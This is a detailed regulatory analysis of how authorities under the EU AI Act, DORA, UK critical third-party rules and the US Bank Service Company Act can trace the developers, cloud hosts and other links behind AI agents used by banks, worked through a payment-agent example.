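Article 14(4) of the 2019 regulation lets an authority demand technical information about a product and "relevant information on the supply chain". The supply-chain wording is the closest thing to a power to ask about dependencies. An authority could use it to make the vendor name the model's developer and, if the vendor knows it, the cloud host. But the information must be relevant to the product's compliance, and an agent that only pays invoices has few rules to comply with. These are mainly the Act's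 bans on certain practices and, if the agent deals with people or generates content, some transparency duties. The authority would therefore struggle to justify asking for the host's name.

The authority would have a much better reason to demand information if the agent also assessed applicants for credit, because such a system will have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider of a high-risk system must also give the authority full access to its documentation and the data it used to develop the system. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

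When a bank uses a high-risk system directly in its financial services, the national financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority. National authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's common supervisory system should also tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to its supervision. A supervisor's finding that several banks' credit agents rely on one model could therefore reach the officials who assess the banks' soundness.

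If an authority investigating a high-risk system can't obtain information about the model inside it, Article 75 lets the authority ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority can therefore reach the model's developer through the AI Office instead of the vendor, but only to finish a particular investigation.

### Systems built on the provider's own model

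The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they use. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is an example. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice, and high-risk systems that financial institutions provide for their own services. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

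The payment agent's vendor uses another company's model, so a national authority still supervises the vendor. If the model's developer sold the bank a payment agent directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the bank. The two authorities would have to cooperate to match the developer's records with the bank's.

Under the new *Article 75a*, the AI Office can seek information about these systems by a simple request or by a decision. A firm may ignore a simple request, but can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. A decision is binding. Mätzler notes that the August requests to model developers were also titled "Simple request for information". But answering is not optional under Article 91, and developers "shall supply" what the Commission requests.

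The AI Office can also enter a firm's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to retain data. A retention order could stop a vendor from deleting its agents' connection logs during an investigation. It is less clear that the AI Office could order a vendor to start keeping such logs, since the text refers to retaining data. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it couldn't simply pass a list of suppliers to a body studying financial stability.

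### The database and the logs

Articles 49 and 71 provide for an EU database of high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, although in practice this depends on the classification rules that start to apply in December 2027. For each system, the provider must enter:

- its own name and contact details, and the system's trade name;
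- the intended purpose, and the components and functions that the system supports;
- a short description of the data and inputs the system uses and of its operating logic;
- whether the system is on the market, and in which member states;
- the declaration that it conforms to the Act, any certificate, and usually the instructions for use.

The registration database has no separate field for the model, the cloud host or outside services. One vendor might name its model in the description of components, while another might write only "large language model". Among deployers, only public authorities and those acting for them have to register, so the database would not identify the banks that use a credit agent. Most entries will be public, but those on law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section, and providers register critical-infrastructure systems nationally.

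Logs could contain more about connections. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Except for one kind of biometric system, the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain, so one vendor might log every web address its agent contacts while another logs only the agent's final decisions and argues that this is enough. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and, under Article 21, give authorities access to them on a reasoned request.

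A vendor can log only its own end of an API call. When the payment agent queries the company register, the register's servers may search several databases or call another company's service, but any record of this stays on those servers. Similarly, the model's developer, not the vendor, holds the record of which data centre processed a request. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell the provider whether such logs exist, and share the relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk.

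### Systemic risk and interactions between agents

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

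A failure that passes from one agent to another fits the part about spreading, but the reference to capabilities is harder to satisfy. Suppose a bank's agent and a payee's agent misread each other's messages and pay the same invoice 40 times. Neither model needs to be especially capable for this to happen, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, even if thousands of firms have the same problem. Recital 110 supports a wider reading, since it mentions the effects of "interaction and tool use" and events that could set off a chain reaction, but recitals aren't binding.

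The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, deals with agents more directly. Its chapter on safety and security lists access to tools and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also suggests ways to make "ecosystems" of agents safer, such as identifying models and using special communication protocols. But the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code treats interactions between agents as a possible contributor to risk, so a developer could reasonably give little attention to duplicate payments.

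The Commission cited these passages of the code in its published answers about AI agents, but called its regulatory thinking "only preliminary". It also said it had invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice, discussed agents as a possible topic for its work. The Commission has been firmer about incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission has not said whether it would ask developers for a list of connections.

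### Could the Commission ask what a model connects to?

The strongest argument that the Commission could demand a list of the tools and agents a model works with rests on the duty of developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks. Under the code, tools and interactions with other AI systems are possible sources of risk, so a sound assessment has to consider them. To judge that assessment, the Commission needs to know which tools and agents the model works with in practice. If a developer tested its model with only a calculator and a search engine, but most customers connect it to payment systems, the tests missed the main use. Article 91 covers "any additional information", so the Commission could ask the developer to compile the list.

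The developer would object that Article 91 covers only information necessary to assess its own compliance. The Act requires the developer to assess risks, not to keep a register of its customers' connections. The Commission could check that assessment with a list of the most common types of tool and a sample of cases. If the Commission demanded every connection so that financial supervisors could see which banks shared a supplier, it would be using Article 91 for a purpose the Act doesn't authorize.

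The objection is convincing against a request for a complete list, but the Commission could defend narrower questions about which tools the developer itself supplies, which kinds of outside system customers most often connect, and which systems an agent reached during a particular incident. It would have less basis for any of these questions if the model had no systemic risk, because the duty to assess such risks would not apply.

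For the payment agent, the developer could name its cloud host and probably the vendor, if the vendor buys access directly, but it may not know about the bank. It may have some evidence that the agent connects to the company register and the payee's agent, because a request to a model usually includes descriptions of the tools it can call, and often their results. But the developer may delete this material quickly or have promised customers not to inspect it. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer receives none of this material.

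The Commission could also change what the documentation must contain. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XI in light of technological developments, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It could add an entry for the tools and agent protocols that a developer supports, and every developer outside the open-source exemption would then have to keep that entry up to date. The entry would still describe the model, so it could name the protocol that the bank's agent uses to reach the payee's agent, but not record that the two agents had been in contact.

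## Registers of technology contracts in EU finance

Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms in the EU to report their technology suppliers to supervisors every year. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers about 20 kinds of firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and crypto-asset service providers. Each must keep a register of information, a structured record of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. In the five-link example, only the bank has this duty, but it may have to name the vendor, the developer and the cloud host.

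### The duty and the filing path

Under Article 28(3) of DORA, a firm must keep its register up to date and hand it over in full when its national authority asks. It must report on its new contracts at least once a year, and tell the authority in good time about any planned contract that will support a "critical or important function". A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with the terms of its licence.

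The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that every firm under DORA, including microenterprises, must keep a register. Member states set the fines, so the penalty for a missing or false register varies by country.

National authorities forward the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the EBA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). The ESAs use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical enough for direct oversight.

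Queng (2025) sets out the timetable in *Registers of information and notification requirements*, an article for the German financial supervisor BaFin. The first registers listed contracts as they stood on 31 March 2025, and national authorities had until 30 April to send them to the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). Later registers list contracts as of 31 December and are due at the ESAs by the following 31 March. BaFin also accepts the annual register as the report on new contracts, which it identifies by comparing the register with the previous year's.

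### Templates, identifiers and ranks

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) prescribes 15 templates that are linked like tables in a database. Four keys connect them: the contract's reference number, the codes for firms and suppliers, a code for the business function, and the type of ICT service. For each contract, the firm enters the annual cost, the start and end dates, and the function that the service supports. If the function is critical or important, the firm adds notice periods, the country the service is provided from, and how badly a disruption would affect the function. It must also say whether it has an exit plan and how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

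Financial firms identify themselves by legal entity identifier (LEI), as in the US repo data. A supplier established in the EU can have an LEI or a European Unique Identifier (EUID), which comes from the EU's business registers, and the financial firm must enter both if the supplier has both. A company outside the EU needs an LEI. Only self-employed individuals may use another identifier, such as a passport number.

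A supplier's rank is its position in the chain. The company that signs the contract with the bank has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. For each subcontractor, the bank also enters the code of the company that receives the service, so a supervisor can reconstruct the chain.

### Entries for the payment agent

If the agent paid invoices for the bank's business customers, and the bank considered this a critical function, the bank's supply-chain template would have three rows. They are shown here as columns, in simplified form and with an invented reference number.

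| Field | Vendor | Model developer | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract reference | PAY-031 | PAY-031 | PAY-031 |
| Type of ICT service | S19 (software as a service) | S19 | S19 |
| Supplier's code | EUID | LEI | LEI |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recipient of the service | Blank | Vendor | Developer |

These entries cover links 1 to 3, and the bank has to get the developer's and the host's details through the vendor. If the vendor's product contained four agents, each running on a different developer's model, the developers would all have rank 2, each with its own host at rank 3.

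The entries don't show what the developer supplies. Every company in a chain is listed under the main contract's service type, so the developer and the host both appear under software as a service, although the host rents out computing infrastructure. The register has no field for a model's name or version. A supervisor could guess that a company that sells only models is supplying one, but Microsoft or Google might be supplying a model, a database or email. A bank may add such details for its own risk management, in any format.

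The developer's place in the chain can also vary. If the vendor buys the model through a cloud company that resells it, the cloud company has rank 2 and the developer might have rank 3. The developer might not appear at all if it only licenses the model's weights to the cloud company and provides no continuing service. To count the banks that depend on one developer, a supervisor would have to search every rank and would still miss some.

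If the agent pays only the bank's own bills, such as those for office cleaning, the bank would probably not consider this a critical or important function. It must still list the vendor, because the register covers all contracts for ICT services, but it can leave out the developer and the host. If the bank's own IT subsidiary supplied the agent, the bank would have to name at least the first supplier outside the group, even for this minor function.

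Even when the function is critical, the bank has to list only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, meaning those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. The model's developer qualifies because the agent can't work without a model, but a company that runs the vendor's customer satisfaction surveys does not.

Each bank decides which of its functions are critical and which subcontractors underpin them, so two banks using the same agent may decide differently. A supervisor who searched the registers for the developer would then find only one of the banks.

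### Which links are ICT services

DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. In its answer to a question published as EIOPA's *DORA030*, the Commission explains that this definition is deliberately broad and that each firm must assess for itself which of its services meet it.

A model that the bank uses through an API under its own contract with the developer almost certainly meets the definition, because it is a digital service that the bank uses continually. Choosing the service type is harder, because none of the 19 types is for AI. One bank might call the API software as a service, and another might call it a cloud platform. A supervisor could still match the two entries by the developer's LEI.

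A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines can depend on it entirely without listing it in the register, because nobody provides an ongoing service and there may be no supplier to name.

For link 4, the answer depends on how the bank uses the company register. A paid subscription would fit the type "provision of data" well. A single free lookup on a public website is hardly an ongoing service. If the agent consults the same free website every day, the bank arguably relies on it continually, but the register of information is a record of contractual arrangements, and the Commission's rules assume a written contract. A lawyer could argue that the website's terms of use are a contract. But then the bank would have to record a reference number and start date for every site its agent visited, which can't be what the drafters intended.

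The payee's agent in link 5 fails the test more clearly. The florist has no contract with the bank and is collecting a debt, not providing a digital service.

Even a standing contract might not bring the connection into the register if the other agent belonged to a bank. The Commission says that when a regulated financial firm provides an ICT service in connection with its regulated financial services, the customer should treat both as a financial service. Suppose the payment agent sends instructions every day to an agent at a second bank, which makes payments abroad. The first bank could depend heavily on that connection and still be right to leave it out of the register.

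The EBA may not give firms more certainty. In April 2025 a law firm asked whether some of the listed service types, such as network infrastructure and hardware, fall within DORA's definition. The EBA rejected the question in July as outside the scope of its question-and-answer process.

### Guidance on AI suppliers

The most relevant guidance for AI suppliers is BaFin's non-binding *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). BaFin treats an AI system as a combination of ICT assets, with the model itself as software. It says that when AI subcontractors support a critical or important function, the firm should know at all times which parties are involved in processing the data. It cites the register rules on this point, and its examples include specialised machine-learning libraries and GPU farms (large collections of AI chips). On this view, a bank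 should identify the companies that provide the computing power as well as its direct vendor.

BaFin also says firms can find it hard to tell whether an application calls an outside AI model through an API. Such a call can turn software that a bank bought as an ordinary program into an AI system. The bank's register might then omit a developer that nobody at the bank knew about.

The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a 31 July statement on cyberattacks that use advanced AI models, encourages firms to keep continuously updated inventories of their IT assets, including APIs and AI components. It also suggests monitoring dependencies on outside APIs, open-source libraries and cloud providers, because attackers can use AI to map these and find single points of failure. Such an inventory could include the company register's API and a downloaded model. But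 the ESAs do not mention the register of information, and they describe these measures as examples, not new requirements. The inventory would stay with the bank unless a supervisor asked to see it.

*Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's advice to technology suppliers, notes that the statement puts no new legal duties on them. But it predicts that financial customers will ask AI suppliers more detailed questions about their subcontractors and cloud infrastructure. Banks could use the answers to fill in ranks 2 and 3.

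### How accurate the registers are

In 2024 the ESAs held a trial run with volunteers. According to workshop slides from the ESAs (2024), 1,039 firms took part, with every member state represented, and only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all the data-quality checks. According to the consultancy EY, half of the rest failed no more than five of the 116 checks. Slightly more than half of all the registers therefore passed all or nearly all of the automatic checks.

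Queng reports that some firms had left mandatory fields empty, and that codes for firms and suppliers were often wrong or missing. Wrong codes do the most damage to a map of dependencies, because if one bank enters a developer's LEI correctly and another mistypes it, the developer looks like two companies with one customer each. The European Commission's own instructions also contained errors, and its *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) amended the field that states which type of code a supplier has.

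The volunteer firms reported more than 25,000 contracts, about 10,000 suppliers and more than 18,000 functions, and rated 80 per cent of the functions critical. EY cautions that most of these registers were incomplete and that firms may have started with their critical functions, so the true share is probably lower. The 6.5 per cent pass rate is also a poor guide to the quality of registers today, because most of the registers tested were incomplete.

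Filing became compulsory in 2025. KPMG's *Neue Meldeanforderungen im Third-Party-Risk-Management* (2025) reports that about 3,600 institutions had to file in Germany alone. It calls this a real feat and says that some other member states started with even less data.

The EBA added a review of the registers' content for the 2026 filing, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*. EY's *DORA register of information quality checks do not stop at submission* explains that the ESAs could reject a register in April even after the national authority had accepted it. The firm would then have to correct it. EY also reports that only about 40 per cent of firms in Luxembourg had filed by 16 March, two weeks before the deadline for most of them, which left little time to fix errors.

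### Industry's complaints

In *DORA Register of Information* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and other firms in wholesale markets, lists problems with the first filing. The European Central Bank provided an Excel template, but national authorities wanted other file formats, so firms had to convert the same register several times. Authorities also differed in how they applied the validation rules from the European Supervisory Authorities. Some rejected a file at the first error without checking the rest. Error messages often didn't explain the problem, which was sometimes only a capital letter. AFME calls the burden significant but gives no cost figure.

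AFME's complaint about legal entity identifiers (LEIs) matters most for AI suppliers. A bank must enter an LEI for a supplier outside the EU, but no general rule requires the supplier to have one. A small American company that supplies a tool to the bank's vendor may see no reason to get one. AFME wants authorities to treat a missing LEI as an error that firms can fix over time, rather than a reason to reject the register.

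Supervisors have met some of these demands. BaFin promised an Excel template to help small firms, and planned to let firms report a contract only once when both DORA and German outsourcing rules apply. Moving the reference date to 31 December gives firms close to the three months AFME asked for, although the ESAs had planned the change before AFME published its paper.

AFME had asked for all changes to the guidance by the end of September 2025, but the EBA announced its content review in mid-February 2026, about two weeks before the Irish filing window opened. Deadlines also still differed between countries. Irish firms had until 31 March, while the Spanish securities regulator, the CNMV, wanted registers by 22 March and accepted corrections until 22 April. Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* (2026), a compliance firm's guide from March, notes that filing procedures still varied between national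 authorities.

### Finding shared suppliers

Despite these faults, a supervisor can use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. If a model developer had a long outage, BaFin could search for the developer's LEI at every rank and see which German firms had reported it, which functions were at risk, and how heavily each function relied on the service. Queng expects supervisors to use the data this way to warn firms early. Supervisors could also use it to find concentrations across the market and dependence on suppliers in one region. The templates record each supplier's parent company, so a supervisor can group subsidiaries that look unrelated.

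The registers are much less useful for tracing a fault from one agent to another, because they list contracts rather than communications between systems. The bank enters what it paid the vendor, but not how many invoices the agent handled or which systems it contacted. If the payee's agent sent false bank details to 50 banks, their registers would not show that the 50 incidents were connected.

The ESAs' copies can also be out of date. Suppose the vendor switches to another developer on 4 January 2027. The bank should soon update its own register, and its national authority can ask for the new version at any time. But the registers that reach the ESAs by 31 March 2027 describe the position on 31 December 2026, so they list the old developer. The ESAs would receive the new developer's name by 31 March 2028, almost 15 months after the switch. If the vendor used the new developer only from February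 to October 2027, that developer might never appear in the ESAs' copies. If the vendor switched to a different model from the same developer, the bank would not have to change any entries in its register.

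## Direct oversight of critical technology suppliers

A bank's register of information can include only what the bank knows about its suppliers. In the EU and the UK, financial authorities can also question a supplier directly once it has been designated as critical to the financial system. US banking agencies need no designation to examine the work that outside companies do for banks. These powers already cover several large cloud companies, but the EU's first list of critical suppliers and the UK's first two rounds of designations include no company that mainly develops AI models.

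### Designation under DORA

Article 31 of DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate critical ICT third-party providers. They must consider how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. Reliance through subcontractors counts, so a model developer could qualify even if it sold only to banks' vendors.

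The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) began their first round of designations with data from the registers of information and then assessed the candidates with national authorities, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's announcement *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that a company has six weeks to object after the ESAs notify it. Some companies are exempt from designation, including financial firms that supply other financial firms and providers that serve only their own group.

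On 18 November 2025 the ESAs named 19 companies as critical technology suppliers. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* also mentions data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Some listed companies sell access to AI models, but the ESAs described the services only as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The ESAs must update the list every year, so a second one is due around the end of 2026.

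Starting from the registers probably makes the ESAs more likely to designate cloud companies than model developers, which are harder to trace in them. The ESAs may therefore underestimate how many banks depend on a developer. A developer could apply for designation, but it would have little reason to, because designation brings inspections.

### Requests, inspections and daily penalties

Each designated provider has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three ESAs. Under Article 37, the Lead Overseer can demand any information it needs for its duties, including contracts, incident reports and details of the companies to which the provider has outsourced its operations. As with Article 75a of the AI Act, the provider may decline a simple request but must comply with a formal decision.

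Article 38 lets the Lead Overseer examine records and request data traffic logs, which could show the outside addresses that a hosted agent contacted. Article 39 lets it enter the company's premises and inspect systems that contribute to services for financial firms. Joint teams of staff from the ESAs and national authorities do this work. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of ESA supervisors at about 30, or fewer than two for each company on the list.

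The Lead Overseer must give a company at least 30 days to cooperate. After that, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The penalties enforce requests for information, investigations and follow-up reports. They don't apply to the Lead Overseer's recommendations, which a company can reject if it explains why. But as a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the company's services.

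### Designation in the UK

Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury designate a supplier if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

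HM Treasury usually designates critical third parties on the recommendation of the financial regulators: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank. Under the Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), a decision should take about six months, including around three for the company to respond in writing. If the regulators recommended designating a model developer in December 2026, the Treasury would decide around June 2027.

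The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 provides payment technology to banks, so the vendor of the payment agent in the five-link example could conceivably qualify too if enough banks came to rely on it.

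The regulators can demand information from a designated company and from other companies in its group. If the company breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but unlike the EU's overseers, they can't fine it.

### The UK mapping rule

A UK rule comes closer than any other duty on suppliers to requiring a map of interconnections. It applies to each "systemic third party service", meaning a service that a designated company provides to financial firms and whose failure could threaten the financial system. Rule 4.7 of the FCA's *CTPS 4 Operational risk and resilience requirements* (2025) gives the company 12 months from designation to identify and document the resources it uses to deliver, support and maintain the service. The company must also document "any internal and external interconnections and interdependencies" between those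 resources. The Bank of England and the PRA have rules that are the same in substance.

The resources include "key nth-party providers", companies anywhere in the supply chain that are essential to the service. JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties* notes that the regulators widened this definition by removing the word "service". A developer that only licenses a model's weights to a cloud company could therefore be included, although it might not appear in a DORA register.

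The regulators' joint guidance, *Operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2024), lists AI models among the resources a map might include, along with data centres, open-source software, security certificates, cables, cooling and electricity. The map should be detailed enough to reveal concentrations and single points of failure. The company should update it at least once a year and after any significant change, such as a new key provider.

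Suppose a designated cloud company sells banks access to an outside developer's model, and the regulators consider this a systemic service. The map would include the developer, the model, the data centres and chips that run it, and the software that checks each customer's identity. It would also include the links between them, which can reveal weaknesses that a list of suppliers would not. For example, if every request has to pass through the same identity check, a fault there would cut off the banks' access to the model even though the model was working.

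The company must send the regulators a self-assessment within three months of designation and then every year. The self-assessment should explain how the company used the mapping to find vulnerabilities. The company doesn't automatically have to file the map itself, but the regulators can then ask for it. The first four companies had to submit their first self-assessments by mid-October 2026 and have until mid-July 2027 to complete their maps.

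Rule 4.4 could help the regulators reach a model developer that the Treasury has not designated. It requires a designated company to take reasonable steps to ensure that its key providers cooperate and give the regulators access to relevant information. A designated cloud company could require this in its contract with the developer, though a developer with a popular model might have the bargaining power to resist.

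The maps have no standard format, so one company might record the exact version of a model while another writes only "third-party models". Regulators would have to reconcile the entries before they could tell whether two cloud companies depended on the same developer. The rule also limits the maps to interconnections between the resources behind a service. A bank's agent that uses the service is a customer's system, so neither the agent nor the websites it visits would appear.

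### The Bank Service Company Act

The US has no comparable system of designation, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 extends federal oversight to work that others do for a bank. Under 12 U.S.C. 1867(c), if a regularly examined bank has certain services performed for it "by contract or otherwise", its federal regulator can examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulator is the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending on the bank. The services include bookkeeping, accounting and similar functions, so the work of an AI agent that pays and records invoices fits well.

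The bank must notify its regulator of the service relationship within 30 days of making the contract or starting the work, whichever comes first. The section requires notice only that the relationship exists, so for the payment agent, the bank would name the vendor but wouldn't have to say which model the agent used or who hosted it.

Regulators could examine a new supplier without first designating it or showing that its failure would threaten the financial system. But the section doesn't require suppliers to map anything or assess themselves every year, so an examiner might find that no map exists. It also sets no daily penalty for a supplier that resists. In practice, the regulator can put pressure on the bank, which needs its supervisor's goodwill more than the supplier does.

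The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate payment and clearing systems as systemically important, but an ordinary cloud company or model developer is neither kind of system. The powers of the Office of Financial Research, which works for the Council, don't cover most technology suppliers either, because those suppliers aren't financial companies.

### The developer and the cloud host

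The three regimes would treat the model developer and the cloud host in the five-link example as follows.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a supplier comes under oversight | Designation by the ESAs | Designation by the Treasury | Performing covered services for a bank |
| Cloud host | Covered if designated, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are | Covered if designated, for services to financial firms | Clearest if the bank buys from the host |
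| Model developer | Not designated; a designated customer may have to disclose its contract | Not designated; may be a key provider to a designated company | Arguable, unless the bank buys from the developer |
| Main sanction | Daily penalty | Censure or restrictions on services | Action against the bank |

The overseers have less access to the host than the table suggests, because the host's customer in this example is the developer. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer can inspect systems "contributing to" services for financial firms, which could include the developer's rented computers. The UK rules mostly cover services that a designated company provides to financial firms, and the developer isn't a financial firm. The regulators could argue that the host serves the bank indirectly, but the host might reply that it is responsible only to its own customer.

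The UK mapping rule also works poorly for link 3 when it binds the host, and much better when it binds the developer. The developer depends on the host, so the host's map of its own resources would show its power supply and software but not necessarily the developer. If the Treasury designated the developer instead, the developer would have to include the host as one of its essential resources.

In the US, an examiner could argue that the model performs much of the work the bank has given to the vendor, and on that basis examine the developer's servers. The developer would answer that it supplies a general-purpose model to the vendor and does no bookkeeping for the bank. That answer would be weaker if the bank bought access to the model directly and used it for payments.

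The words "or otherwise" also make it unclear whether the bank must report link 4, where the company register checks payees for the bank's agent. A literal reading might count this as a clerical service performed without a contract and require the bank to notify its regulator. But a public website that answers anyone's query is hardly working for the bank, and a separate notice for every website an agent used would overwhelm the regulator.

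### What a cloud company could report about agents

How much a designated cloud company knows about an agent depends on what it sells. If it only rents out computers, it knows which customer is paying and can record the outside addresses those computers contact, but encryption usually hides the messages. It may not know that an agent is running on them. If it sells access to models, its billing records show which accounts used which model. If it also provides the software that runs the agent, it may have a list of the agent's tools and a log of each call.

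In that last case, the cloud company could report the payment agent's visit to the company register and its contact with the payee's agent, but the logs might not identify the bank. If the vendor has one cloud account for all its customers, the cloud company sees the vendor's name and needs the vendor to separate one bank's activity from another's. Some customers also hold their own encryption keys. Under the UK guidance's rules on returning data when a service ends, a cloud company can't be expected to decrypt data when only the customer has the key.

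The florist that receives the payment might run its agent on the same cloud. A UK regulator could ask the cloud company about its service to the bank, but the florist's hosting is outside the regime because the florist isn't a financial firm. The cloud company might therefore have both ends of link 5 in its records and report only one. The regime leaves out agents at hospitals, power companies and shops for the same reason.

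Regulators can obtain some information about these other customers. The UK guidance tells designated companies to treat anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service as covered by the rules. If shopping agents used so much of a shared model service that banks' payments slowed, the regulators could ask how much capacity other industries used. They would probably need totals rather than the names of shops.

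In October 2026, the UK government proposed a power that would extend beyond finance, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposing the amendment, a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. This would not in itself require the developer to list the agents that use its models.

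### Whether to designate model developers

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in finance on 20 January 2026, according to the inquiry page for *AI in financial services* (2025). The committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reported the committee's concern that UK finance was "overly reliant" on a few US technology firms.

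In its reply, published in April, the Treasury agreed with the Committee that adopting AI safely offers significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over the regime, Computer Weekly reported.

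In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) wrote that the law allows the Treasury to designate an AI provider if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. But she said financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, although the risk could grow quickly.

The Treasury has since designated the main cloud companies, which meets much of the Committee's demand. These companies also sell AI models, so the regulators may be able to oversee some model services through them. But as of early December, the Treasury had not designated any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

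Supporters of designation can point to how heavily banks now rely on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important in the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of outside suppliers' systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances. A regulator with statutory powers could ask a developer questions that a single bank would struggle to get answered.

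Designation could also help with the poorly announced model changes that the FSB warned about. Under the UK rules, a designated developer would have to assess, record and test any change to a systemic service before making it. Its map would show whether it could move that service to another cloud host during an outage.

The survey figures cover all outside AI, from large language models to narrow fraud detectors, and don't show how many banks would fail to make payments if one developer's service stopped. In the 2024 survey, the top three model providers made up 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named, while the top three cloud providers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers named, according to FIN.'s *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*. On those figures, it made sense to start with the cloud. A bank may also be able to switch models more easily than clouds,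 especially if its vendor already supports several models, but it would still have to test how the agent behaved with the new one.

Opponents also worry that regulation will delay access to new models. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. She uses these figures to argue against the cyber bill, but they don't show that financial oversight causes delays. DORA does impose one burden that the UK regime doesn't. If the ESAs designate a company from outside the EU, it must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months or financial firms may no longer use its services. This would matter little to a large developer with a European office, but a smaller one might stop selling to banks.

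Another objection is that banks might check a designated developer less carefully because they assume the authorities have approved it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation and that banks remain responsible for their own checks. A developer might still benefit from the impression of official approval.

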